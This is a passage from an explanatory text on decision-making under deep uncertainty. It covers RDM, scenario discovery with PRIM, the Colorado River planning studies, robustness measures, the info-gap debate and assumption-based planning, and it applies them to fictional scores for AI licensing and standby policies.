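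Each future is one full set of values for the uncertainties, and there are usually far too many to run. Ten uncertainties with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 futures, and testing three policies in each would take 177,147 runs. Analysts therefore test a sample of futures. A common method, Latin hypercube sampling, spreads the sample across the full range of each uncertainty. To get 1,000 futures, a team divides every range into 1,000 equal slices and uses each slice exactly once, in random combinations.

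### Running, mending and running again

The analysts then run each policy through every future in the sample and record whether it met its goals. If standby fails mainly in futures where capabilities jump and the government takes months to bring its powers into force, they can try to fix it. Lempert's group distinguishes shaping actions, which make the failure conditions less likely, from hedging actions, which help if those conditions occur anyway. Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would be a shaping action, because it could give the government more warning. A power to freeze a release for 60 days while the full procedure runs would be a hedging action.

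The amended policy goes back through the same futures. Perhaps it now fails in half as many, but imposes more pointless freezes in the futures where progress is gradual. The team puts these trade-offs in front of the people making the decision, who may accept them, ask for another version, or realise that they left something out of the four lists. The analysts also look for futures that would overturn their own conclusions. Several rounds are normal. RDM leaves the final choice to the decision-makers, so two ministers with the same results can still prefer different policies. (Analysts can score success across futures in several ways, and the scores don't always rank policies in the same order.)

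In an early application of the method, Lempert and David Robalino asked whether a government trying to cut greenhouse gas emissions should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. Their model of how businesses adopt new energy technology had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only futures that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous 50 years, then used a search algorithm to pick as varied a set as possible. This gave them 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

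A tax alone and a tax with subsidies consistently did better than subsidies alone or doing nothing. The tax alone was best in futures where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, but the combination did only slightly worse in those futures and much better in the others.

### When probabilities come in

Up to this point, Robalino and Lempert hadn't said how likely any of the 1,611 futures was. They now drew a map with the probability of serious climate damage on one axis and the probability of obstacles to new technology on the other. A line divided the beliefs that favoured the tax from those that favoured the combination, so readers could find their own view on the map and see which policy it implied. Even fairly modest expectations of damage or obstacles favoured the combination.

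The arithmetic is simple when there are two policies and one set of failure conditions. Suppose policy B does better than policy A by an amount a if the failure conditions occur, and worse by an amount b if they don't. If q is the probability of those conditions, B has the better average when q × a is greater than (1 − q) × b, which works out as

q > b / (a + b).

Let A be the original standby policy and B the version with the 60-day freeze. If the freeze saves 40 when capabilities jump and wastes 10 when they don't, B is better on average than A when the probability of a jump is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. As in the earlier licensing example, ministers need to argue about the probability only if their estimates fall on different sides of that threshold.

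Forecast-first planning would have required a probability for every future, but RDM requires only one here. If one minister puts it at 10 per cent and another at 30, RDM has shown them where they disagree but can't settle the disagreement.

### Finding the failures with a shrinking box

After thousands of runs, analysts use a statistical search called scenario discovery to find what the failures have in common. They label each run a failure or a success, then look for a short description, in terms of the uncertainties, that covers as many failures and as few successes as possible. They usually use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

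With only two uncertainties, each run would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and PRIM would draw a rectangle around all the dots and then shrink it towards the failures. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, an exploratory modelling tool for transport planners, PRIM tries cutting a thin slice off the high or low end of the box for each uncertainty in turn. Of the resulting boxes, it keeps the one in which failures are most concentrated, then repeats the process. The algorithm is called "patient" because the slices are thin, so one bad cut does little damage.

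In an invented example, standby fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The starting box contains every run, so its failure rate is 20 per cent. PRIM removes a tenth of the runs at each step, and the 100 runs with the slowest AI progress include only two failures. Removing them leaves 198 failures in 900 runs, or 22 per cent. PRIM makes this cut if no other cut leaves a higher failure rate. About 16 cuts later, the box is down to 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. An analyst could describe this box as "capabilities double in under five months, and the government needs more than eight months to use its powers".

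Two numbers show how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures:

coverage = 150 / 200 = 75 per cent

density = 150 / 180 = 83 per cent

The box misses 50 failures, which are scattered among the other 820 runs, and it wrongly includes 30 successes. Analysts can usually improve coverage or density only by lowering the other. Shrinking the box to 100 runs with 96 failures would raise density to 96 per cent but cut coverage to 48 per cent. Going back to the starting box would give full coverage but a density of only 20 per cent. If the 50 missed failures matter, the team can remove the runs in the first box and run PRIM again on the rest, which may identify a different set of conditions under which the policy fails.

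People must also be able to understand the result. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the open-source modelling package EMA Workbench, uses data from 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. PRIM's first box holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so density is 100 per cent and coverage is 51 per cent. But the box limits six inputs, and few ministers would remember a scenario with six conditions. An analyst might well accept a lower density to reduce the number of conditions to two or three.

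A density of 83 per cent means that standby failed in 83 per cent of the runs the analysts chose to put in that part of the sample. This is not the probability of failure under those conditions, which could be quite different, and it doesn't measure how likely those conditions are.

PRIM's boxes are also rectangular, which can make them fit the failures poorly. Standby fails when the lead time for a response is longer than the warning time, whether the two are eight months and five or three months and two. On a chart of lead time against warning time, these failures fill a triangle, so any rectangle will either leave out some failures or include some successes. Analysts can avoid this problem if they think to give PRIM the difference between the two times as an extra input.

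### The Colorado River

One of the largest planning studies to use RDM looked at the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. In 1922 the states divided 15 million acre-feet a year equally between an upper and a lower group (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). The United States promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year in a 1944 treaty. The river can't reliably supply that much, and nobody knows how much a warmer climate will shrink it.

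The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the Colorado River's big dams, worked with the seven basin states on the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), which looks ahead to 2060. The bureau had first hired RAND to try out RDM. The uncertainties were river flow, demand for water, and the rules for running the two largest reservoirs after 2026. For flow, the team used the measured record, reconstructions of much older climates, and climate models. Combining these flows with six demand scenarios and two sets of reservoir rules produced 23,508 futures. The bureau's existing planning model simulated the river month by month in each future.

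The team worked with experts on each use of the river to choose thresholds for failure. One was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month. At that level, the lower of southern Nevada's intakes could no longer pump. With no new action, the lake fell below 1,000 feet in 13 per cent of the simulated flow sequences between 2012 and 2026, and in 40 per cent between 2041 and 2060. The Bureau of Reclamation weighted each source of flow data equally when calculating these percentages, so the 40 per cent isn't a forecast of how likely the lake is to fall that low.

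Scenario discovery identified the conditions that made the states vulnerable, which was more useful to them than the percentages. The lower states were vulnerable if long-run flow averaged under 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged under 13 million. The team called this "Low Historical Supply" because such conditions had already occurred in the measured record, so even a state official who distrusted climate models had a reason to worry. The climate projections that produced the same conditions were all at least 2°F warmer than the past, which is why they included some with slightly more rain and snow. The upper states were vulnerable to a different set of conditions, "Declining Supply", which appeared only in projections of the future.

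The team then built four packages of measures, drawing on conservation in cities and on farms, wastewater reuse, desalination and other options. One package prioritized reliable supply and another prioritized the environment. A third combined all the measures in those two, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. In the futures with declining supply, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the reliability and all-inclusive packages, which cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

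The analysis changed the plan in two ways. Water agencies traditionally project demand and then schedule projects to meet it. In the new packages, a project would start only when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a set point, so the states wouldn't pay for plants they didn't need if the future turned out wet. The states and the bureau also began developing the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures, without first agreeing on how dry the river would get.

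In many of the driest futures, none of the four packages was enough. In follow-up work at RAND, Evan Bloom found that those futures would have to be roughly 30 per cent likely to change the decision. Anyone who thinks a severe decline is at least that likely should look beyond the four packages to bigger changes, such as new water markets or different pricing.

The Bureau of Reclamation has since applied these methods to an actual decision about how to run the reservoirs after the current rules expire in 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental impact statement, explains why it doesn't give probabilities. (DMDU stands for decision-making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods that includes RDM.) Scientists have no agreed way to say how likely each flow sequence is, and the percentages in an ordinary risk analysis can change a lot depending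 on which sequences are used. The government overlooks real dangers if those sequences turn out too mild and pays for unnecessary cuts if they turn out too harsh.

The bureau combined 400 flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels to make 1,200 futures for each proposed set of rules. It ranked the proposals by the share of futures in which they met a given goal, then used PRIM to find where they failed. To keep the results simple, it gave PRIM one measure of flow at a time. It set each threshold so that about 90 per cent of the futures on the safe side met the goal.

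One of the proposals, Supply Driven, is likely to let Lake Powell, the other large reservoir, fall below 3,500 feet if the river has a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The lake's dam stops generating power at 3,490 feet. The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year. A repeat of those years would therefore probably cause the failure, and planners can see this without choosing between climate models.

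The Bureau of Reclamation carried out more than 100 such analyses, covering 17 subjects that included electricity, fish and dust. It needed three to six meetings with specialists on each subject, mostly to agree on what would count as failure. A similar exercise for AI governance would probably need as many meetings and involve more heated disagreement.

The final statement came out in July 2026. A summary by RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the river model, describes the same test against 400 flow sequences. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) says one aim of its range of options was to inform decision-makers and the public about trade-offs. The method can do that, but it can't add water to the river. The January draft, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), warned that in critically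 dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

### What a model of AI policy would need

The Colorado team had about a century of flow records, dams with written operating rules, and a river model already in use. A team comparing waiting, licensing and standby would have much less to work with. The table lists the main inputs the second team would need.

| Input | Part of XLRM | Where it could come from | Can anyone supply it yet? |
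|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and investment | X | Past trends, data centres under construction | Yes, as a range |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | X | Developers' private records | Only roughly |
| Time from first warning sign to serious harm | X | No close precedent | **No** |
| Time to pass a licensing law and staff a regulator | X | Earlier laws and regulators | Yes, as a range |
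| Details of each policy, including triggers | L | The government's own proposals | Yes |
| How developers respond to a licence: comply, move abroad or hide results | R | Other regulated industries, loosely | **No** |
| How much of the harm a licence prevents | R | Very few field tests of safeguards | **No** |
| Cost of delayed products and research | M | Economic estimates | Only roughly |
| How much certain cost is worth bearing to avoid an unlikely catastrophe | M | Political judgement | Ministers have to decide |

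Two of the three inputs marked "No" are relationships, and those gaps are the hardest to work around. An analyst who doesn't know how fast AI will progress can run the model with slow, medium and fast progress, but only if they know enough about how a licence changes a developer's behaviour to write the equation that uses those values. Robalino and Lempert could at least discard any future that failed to reproduce 50 years of economic history, but no country has a history of licensing frontier AI that would allow the same check.

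The team could guess a very wide range for each missing input and see whether the exact value matters. If standby beats waiting across the whole range, it doesn't. If the order flips, that input is worth researching. The amount of harm a licence prevents would almost certainly flip the order, since a licence that prevents none is never worth its cost. That result is unsurprising, but the team can also use the model to find how much harm a licence would have to prevent to be worthwhile.

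In the earlier toy example, licensing was worth its cost c when p × h, the probability of early arrival times the harm, was greater than c. If a licence prevents only a share e of that harm, e × p × h has to be greater than c. If h is twenty times c, a licence has to prevent more than a third of the harm to be worthwhile for the minister who puts the probability of early arrival at 15 per cent, but only about 7 per cent for the colleague who puts it at 70 per cent. They could then ask people who have run licensing schemes for drugs or aircraft whether preventing a third of the harm is realistic, which is an easier question than when AGI will arrive.

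Many organisations also can't afford RDM because detailed models are expensive to build. Lempert's group has called for quicker versions that rely on expert judgement and on models built with the people affected. These may suit AI better anyway, because a large model containing two invented relationships and a guessed warning time would look more reliable than it was.

### What the authors did not think of

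The main objection to RDM is that although a computer can try thousands of combinations of uncertainties, it can vary only the ones someone has listed. The published studies give this objection some support.

Robalino and Lempert assumed that new technology would never spread faster than the fastest rates seen in the past. That seems sensible for power stations, but a similar rule in a model of AI would exclude every future in which AI arrives suddenly, and the remaining 1,611 would look as varied as before. Robalino and Lempert also searched for futures that would contradict their conclusions. Because they had focused on a handful of the 30 inputs, they used an algorithm to search the others. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no counterexample. This protects well against an overlooked combination of the 30 inputs, but not against an input the model leaves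 out.

In the Colorado River model, a single simulated manager started the next water project whenever the lakes or the river fell past a set point. In reality, seven state governments have to agree. According to *Colorado River Insights, 2025* (2025), by December 2025 the reservoirs were more than two-thirds empty and the states' tradition of managing crises together may have reached its breaking point. A model whose manager never has to negotiate would not have revealed that danger, however many river flows the analysts tried. An AI policy model would have the same flaw if it assumed that the government always uses its standby powers when the trigger is met.

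The choice of ranges is a less obvious problem. Suppose standby fails whenever capabilities grow more than fivefold in a year. If analysts sample growth evenly between onefold and sixfold, standby fails in 20 per cent of runs. If they sample up to elevenfold, the same policy fails in 60 per cent, even though nothing in the world has changed. Analysts also usually sample the inputs independently, which can produce many odd combinations, such as very sudden progress and many evenly matched developers. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* illustrates the difficulty with water users on the Colorado River. Such assumptions can affect which uncertainties look most important and which policies look most robust.

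The breaking point is more reliable than the share of futures in which a policy succeeds, because it depends less on which futures are sampled. In the example, standby fails above fivefold growth under either range, just as the 11.9 million acre-feet figure for Lake Powell doesn't depend on how often such droughts appear in the sample. A minister should therefore put more trust in "this policy fails if growth is more than fivefold" than in "this policy succeeds in 80 per cent of futures". When several uncertainties interact, the breaking point is harder to isolate and the sampling matters again.

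Defenders of RDM reply that forecasters leave things out too, and that comparing several models reveals more of the omissions than one forecast would. The 2012 Colorado study, for example, tested whether the upper states would fail to deliver the water they owed downstream. Using only the measured record, the Bureau of Reclamation found that the share of simulations with a shortfall rose by about 1 percentage point by 2060. With flows from climate models, the share reached 17 to 25 per cent, depending on demand. A planner with one forecast based on the past would have seen almost no problem, and wouldn't have known that the result depended on the choice of data.

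The written list of assumptions also helps, because other people can read it and object. The bureau put a version of its river model online in 2023, and by November 2025 its 791 registered users had designed 356 strategies. Work with the tool played a major part in shaping one of the proposals in the draft statement. Users could invent policies and set their own goals, but they were still using the bureau's model of the river.

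This reply is convincing as a comparison with a single forecast, but weaker as a defence against surprise, because several models can omit the same possibility, especially if people with similar training built them all. Five models of AI licensing might differ in almost every other way and still all be built on the assumption that developers report their test results honestly. A team could reduce that risk by showing its four lists, before running any models, to people with different reasons to find fault with them, such as former laboratory staff, foreign regulators and companies that oppose licensing.

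## Measures of robustness and why they can disagree

An RDM analysis gives ministers a large table with a row for each policy, a column for each future and a score in every cell. To call one policy more robust than another, someone has to reduce each row to a single number. Several reasonable methods do this, and they can rank the same policies differently.

The table below uses fictional scores and is small enough to check by hand. The scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and each combines safety with the losses from delayed products and research.

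| | Fast and dangerous | Fast and manageable | Slow and dangerous | Slow and manageable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 | 90 | 40 | 95 |
| Strict licensing | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Standby (testing capacity with triggers) | 45 | 80 | 65 | 80 |

Waiting does very well if AI turns out to be manageable and badly if it doesn't. Licensing gives middling results in every future. Standby has a small downside in the manageable futures, and it limits the harm in the fast and dangerous one but doesn't prevent all of it.

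### Turning a row into a number

Expected value, the EU of forecast-first planning, weights each score by the probability of its future. Suppose the fast and dangerous future has probability p, the two manageable futures share the rest equally, and nobody expects the slow and dangerous one. Then

EU(waiting) = 10p + 92.5(1 − p)

EU(licensing) = 60p + 50(1 − p)

EU(standby) = 45p + 80(1 − p).

Waiting is best when p is below about 26 per cent, standby when it is between about 26 and 67 per cent, and licensing when it is higher. Giving the slow and dangerous future a 20 per cent chance lowers the two thresholds to about 11 and 56 per cent.

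People without probabilities sometimes give every future the same weight, a rule called Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. The averages are then 58.75 for waiting, 55 for licensing and 67.5 for standby.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, ignores everything except each policy's worst result:

choose the a with the largest min over s of u(a, s).

The worst results are 10 for waiting, 50 for licensing and 45 for standby, so licensing is the best option under maximin. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, uses a puzzle to show how cautious this rule is. The reader may open only one of a set of sealed envelopes. One holds either 201 or 202 Australian dollars, and another might hold only 2 dollars or might hold 4 million. Someone using maximin chooses the first because it guarantees at least 201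 dollars.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage published in 1951, compares each policy with the best that was available in the same future:

regret(a, s) = (max over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s),

choose the a with the smallest max over s of regret(a, s).

If AI is fast and dangerous, licensing has the best score, 60, so a government that waited has a regret of 50. If AI is slow and manageable, waiting has the best score, 95, so a government that licensed has a regret of 45. Standby does best on this measure because its largest regret is only 15, compared with 45 for licensing and 50 for waiting.

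Satisficing counts the futures in which a policy is good enough. With n futures and a threshold t,

share(a) = (number of futures in which u(a, s) ≥ t) / n.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends something close to this as a standard of rational choice when probabilities are unreliable. Under this standard, people first ask what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that delivers it in the widest set of circumstances.

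The difficulty is choosing the threshold t. At 50, licensing passes in all four futures, standby in three and waiting in two. At 60, standby still passes in three but licensing drops to two. At 85, only waiting passes in any future. An official who sets the threshold after seeing the table can therefore justify any of the three policies. The Colorado River planners had less freedom to do this because they could use the lake level at which a pump stops working, but few thresholds in AI policy are as objective.

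Other measures fall between these. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of a policy's best and worst scores, with weights that the decision-maker chooses. In this table, standby wins if the worst score gets 30 to 80 per cent of the weight. Another measure rewards a high average and penalises variation, even when it comes from unusually good scores, so it would penalise waiting partly for its score of 95.

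### What the measures disagree about

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks every such calculation into three steps. The analyst decides whether to keep the raw scores or convert them into regrets or passes and fails, then which futures to count, and finally how to combine the results. Maximin and minimax regret both count only one future per policy, so in this example they disagree entirely because of the first step. Standby's worst score is 45, and licensing's is 50. But no policy on the list scores above 60 in the future where standby scores 45, whereas a government that chose licensing and scored 50 could have scored 90 or 95 with another policy. Ministers choosing between the two measures are deciding whether to guard against low scores or against scoring far below what another policy would have achieved.

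McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the problem. A pass/fail measure suits a city's water supply, because the city must not run out. Regret suits a planner who worries about paying for reservoirs that turn out to be unnecessary. The more severe a failure would be, the more weight the worst futures should get. The advice is sensible, but AI policy seems to fit all three descriptions at once. A catastrophe seems to be a limit that the government must not cross, but the government also has reason to worry about losing research to restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

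The measures don't always conflict. If one policy beats another in every future, McPhail and colleagues note, their order is the same on any measure. None of the three policies here beats another in all four columns. Earlier comparisons they list had mixed results. In 2007 Lempert and a colleague found that maximising expected utility, taking precautions and using RDM led to similar results. In 2015 another team found that the choice of measure could significantly change the decision, although the team's two regret measures tended to agree.

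Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. If someone adds a moratorium on frontier AI, scoring 95, 5, 70 and 5, it comes last, with a largest regret of 90. But its 95 raises the best score in the fast and dangerous future, so standby's largest regret goes up from 15 to 50 while licensing's stays at 45. Licensing now wins because of a policy that came last. A lobbyist could therefore change the recommendation by proposing an extreme policy.

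### A late trigger and an abused power

Standby's score of 45 in the fast and dangerous future depends on the trigger firing in time. If it fires late, the score might be 10, no better than waiting.

The table has no future in which a government abuses its new powers, for example by refusing licences to companies that criticise it. Suppose we keep the original scores and add this as a fifth future, in which waiting scores 75, licensing 15 and standby 20. The next table shows which policy comes out best in each version.

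| Measure | Original table | Trigger fires late | Abuse added to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | Standby | Waiting and standby tie | Waiting |
| Maximin | Licensing | Licensing | Standby |
| Minimax regret | Standby | **Licensing** | **Waiting** |
| Share of futures scoring 50 or more | Licensing | Licensing | Licensing |
| Share of futures scoring 60 or more | Standby | Standby | Waiting and standby tie |

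When the trigger fires late, standby's largest regret rises to 50, the same as waiting's, and licensing becomes the best option by this measure, with a largest regret of 45. Licensing overtakes standby once standby's score in that future drops below 15. With a threshold of 60, though, standby's pass rate doesn't change, because its original score of 45 in that future and its new score of 10 are both fails. A minister who saw only pass rates couldn't tell that the trigger had fired late.

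Adding the abuse scenario gives licensing a largest regret of 60 and standby a largest regret of 55. Waiting's is still 50, the lowest of the three, so minimax regret selects waiting. Maximin now selects standby, because its worst score is 20, while the worst scores of the other two options are 10 and 15.

Neither result depends on how likely abuse is, so a one-in-a-million chance would change the recommendation as much as a one-in-two chance. But if the original four futures share the remaining probability equally, waiting has a higher expected value than standby only when abuse is more than about 14 per cent likely.

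### Whether the list of futures hides probabilities

Bayesians, who think people should express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, can object that the other measures also depend on judgements about probability. Whoever made the table included abuse as the fifth future but left out one in which the regulator accidentally publishes every model it tests, presumably because they judged abuse likely enough to matter and the leak too unlikely. That judgement is crude, since a future is either on the list or off it.

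In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise the related worry that a measure of robustness seems to amount to a measure of probability, which people under deep uncertainty are supposed to lack. They think the worry may be answerable. They also offer a defence of satisficing based on approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In this analogy, the futures are the voters, and a policy gets a vote from each future in which it does well enough.

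The comparison with an election is useful, but there is no register of futures to match the register of voters. Suppose a team splits each manageable future into three, according to which country leads in AI, and leaves the scores unchanged. Waiting now has the best equal-weight average across the eight futures, at about 76 against 74 for standby. If another team starts from the original four futures and splits the fast and dangerous one into five, to cover theft, accident, sabotage, misuse and war, licensing has both the best average and the highest share of scores of 60 or more. The two teams get different winners on the average, though neither has learned anything new about the world. Splitting futures does not affect maximin or minimax regret, which depend only on extremes, but a single new future can overturn their results.

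Bayesians can also work backwards from a choice to the beliefs that would justify it. In the original table, licensing has a higher expected value than standby only if the fast and dangerous future is more than 25 per cent likely, however one divides the remaining probability among the other futures. A minister who thinks that future is 5 per cent likely but chooses licensing by maximin is choosing an option that has a lower expected value than standby by their own estimate.

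The minister could answer that a catastrophe would be far worse than the scores reflect. A Bayesian would reply that the minister should then change the scores. If the other 95 per cent is split between the manageable futures, as assumed earlier, licensing has the higher expected value only if standby's score in the fast and dangerous future falls from 45 to below −510. Some people think an AI catastrophe would be that bad. They should say so openly, so that others can question it, and explain why licensing would still score 60 in the same future.

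The Bayesian case against leaving out probabilities is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't imply that a government has to agree on probabilities before it can act. In the World Bank paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte, Lempert and colleagues (2014) call forecast-first planning "agree-on-assumptions" and decision-first planning "agree-on-decisions". They argue that when people disagree deeply, insisting on shared assumptions leads to bias, gridlock and plans that fail if the future differs from the projection.

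They also have evidence that experts' probabilities can be poor even on a familiar subject. Every year the US Federal Reserve asks economists for a range that they are 90 per cent sure will contain the next year's change in GDP. From 1993 to 2010, the actual figure fell outside the range in 6 years out of 18, about three times as often as it should have. AI forecasters have a much shorter record to learn from. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the economists' ranges were still right in 12 of those years, and that the remedy for overconfidence is a wider range.

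The example partly supports both sides. Three ministers who put p at 30, 40 and 60 per cent would all choose standby in the original table, without changing their minds about AI. They need only a rough estimate, because they would choose standby at any p between 26 and 67 per cent. But a colleague who put p at 15 per cent would still prefer to wait, whatever process was used.

Their agreement also depends on the trigger. If the trigger fires late and standby scores 10, standby no longer has the highest expected value at any p. Waiting is best below about 46 per cent and licensing is best above it, so the ministers at 30 and 40 per cent disagree with the one at 60. Standby would be best only between about 33 and 55 per cent if it scored 35, and never if it scored below about 25. So the defenders are right that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the odds, provided one option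 does tolerably well under all of their beliefs. Before meeting again about timelines, these ministers should find out whether standby would score more than about 25 if dangerous AI arrived suddenly.

### Info-gap and its critics

Info-gap decision theory starts from a rough estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a policy stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it for cases in which nobody knows how large the error might be. If x̃ is the estimate of an uncertain quantity x, U(α, x̃) is the set of values within a distance α of it, and r is the lowest acceptable result, then a policy's robustness is

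α̂(a, r) = max { α ≥ 0 : min over x in U(α, x̃) of R(a, x) ≥ r },

where R(a, x) is the result of policy a when the true value is x. In other words, the analyst widens the error around the estimate until the policy first fails.

Suppose the best estimate of p, the uncertain quantity in the original example, is 20 per cent, and an option must have an expected score of at least 55. Licensing scores 52 at that estimate, so it has no robustness. Waiting meets the requirement until p reaches about 45 per cent, so the estimate can be 25 percentage points too low. Standby is the most robust, because it meets the requirement until p reaches about 71 per cent, which allows an error of 51 points.

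The answer changes with the requirement. If ministers insist on 75, only waiting qualifies, and it can tolerate an error of barely one point. If they will accept 50, licensing qualifies at every value of p. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this "preference reversal" and considers it appropriate, because the right choice depends on what people need. Info-gap also measures opportuneness, which is how wrong the estimate must be before a wonderful result becomes possible. If "wonderful" means 90, waiting could achieve it if p were about 17 points below the estimate, and standby never could.

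Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has attacked the theory for years on two grounds. One is that it isn't new, because he proves that info-gap is a special case of Wald's maximin. The problem can be written as a game in which a minister chooses a policy and a distance α, and p then takes its worst value within that distance. The minister gets a payoff of α if the policy still meets its requirement and nothing if it doesn't. The policy that maximises the worst payoff is the one with the greatest info-gap robustness.

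His more serious complaint is that the analysis is local, meaning that it explores outwards from one estimate and stops at the first failure. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is probably poor, so a policy that works near it may not work near the true value. Sniedovich also shows that adding more distant possibilities does not change the answer. He gives the example of an investor dividing money between two assets, with a required return of 10. The most robust choice is to put 60 per cent in the first asset if the estimated values are 16 and 14, but half if both are 20. Without good reason to trust either pair of estimates, the investor has no basis for choosing between the two splits.

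The policy example has the same weakness. If the requirement is 55 and p is estimated at 20 per cent, standby is the most robust policy. If p is estimated at 70 per cent, standby can tolerate an error of only about one point, while licensing can tolerate 20. Ministers who disagree about p would therefore still disagree about which policy to choose.

In answers to common questions, Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis isn't local, because α usually has no upper limit and the sets keep expanding. He accepts that anyone can describe an info-gap choice as maximin after the fact by assuming the person had a suitable worst case in mind. But using maximin requires knowing how wrong the estimate could be, while using info-gap requires knowing what result you need, and the two can lead to different policies. In his 2012 article, he says that Sniedovich's criticism "misses the point". He argues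 that if a policy can tolerate a very large error, people can be confident in it far from the estimate. Otherwise, they should be confident in it only near the estimate, and analysts have to judge which case they are in.

On maximin, Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim is right that the two methods require different things of a minister. On locality, Sniedovich has the better argument. A tolerance of 51 points is clearly large for a probability, which can't go outside 0 to 100 per cent, but many quantities in AI policy have no such limits. Suppose standby still works when capabilities grow at twice the expected rate. Whether that is a large tolerance depends on how often forecasts of AI progress are wrong by a factor of two, so an analyst judging it still has to estimate a probability.

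Other researchers agree with Sniedovich on this. McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison because it measures robustness only around one expected future. They add that it assumes every uncertain input becomes more uncertain at the same rate. Hayes and colleagues list sensitivity to the initial estimate among four concerns about how people use the theory. Sniedovich quotes them in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013).

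Ben-Haim's best argument may be that a more robust policy is sometimes also more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In his simplest case, an official knows exactly what the existing policy will achieve but very little about a new one. Keeping the existing policy is certain to succeed if it is good enough and certain to fail if it isn't, in which case the new policy can't be less likely to succeed. The official can therefore make the best choice without estimating any probabilities. Ben-Haim says this link between robustness and success holds in many important situations, "though not invariably". A government regulating frontier AI faces a harder choice because it doesn't know for certain what any of its three options, including waiting, would achieve.

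A team that still wants to use info-gap can repeat the analysis from several estimates and report where the recommendation changes. With a requirement of 55, standby is the most robust policy until the estimate of p passes about 61 per cent, and licensing is the most robust above that. The threshold for expected value is close to this, with licensing doing better than standby above 67 per cent. A minister whose estimate is well below both figures can therefore choose standby over licensing without settling the argument between Ben-Haim and Sniedovich.

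## Plans that change when agreed signals appear

The standby option depends on a trigger that comes early enough to act on. Planners have several methods for deciding in advance what to watch, what reading should prompt action and what to do then. Three of the best known are Assumption-Based Planning, Dynamic Adaptive Planning and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been extending current trends into one most likely future, and then the Soviet threat that it had planned around disappeared. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an existing plan and improve it in five steps:

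1. List the important assumptions, meaning claims about the future that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
2. Identify the ones that some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less safe.
4. Choose shaping actions to keep an assumption true (or to break it, if that would be welcome).
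5. Choose hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that matter most "load-bearing". They can be hard to find because organisations rarely write them down. For decades, the US Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because Europe was overrun, because European governments asked the Americans to leave, or because the threat went away. The threat went away, though this wouldn't have looked like the most plausible of the three.

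The RAND team wanted to find events that might make the Army's assumptions wrong over the next 30 years. It asked 16 colleagues, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's purpose had become. One question was whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions. The team used the questions to see which changes the experts thought could matter, without asking them to predict any.

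A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues expect ambiguity to be the harder problem. For example, even if the UN intervened in each of the next seven conflicts, that wouldn't clearly show that it was replacing the United States as the world's policeman.

Shell found a clearer signpost in the 1980s, when it was considering a very large platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment depended on gas prices staying high, and prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of the oil and gas market. Shell's planners reasoned that Europe would drop the limit only after major Soviet reform, so they listed people who might lead it. Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan were both on the list, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Dewar and colleagues take this story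 from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, and it may be neater than the actual events.

A government could examine its standby plan for AI in the same way:

| Assumption | Signpost that it is weakening | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers show government testers their strongest models | Former staff report stronger models in use inside a company | Protect whistleblowers and make access a legal duty | A power to inspect records of computing use |
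| Tests reveal a dangerous capability before it harms anyone | An incident involves an ability that the tests missed | Pay for harder tests | An emergency team that can act without a test result |
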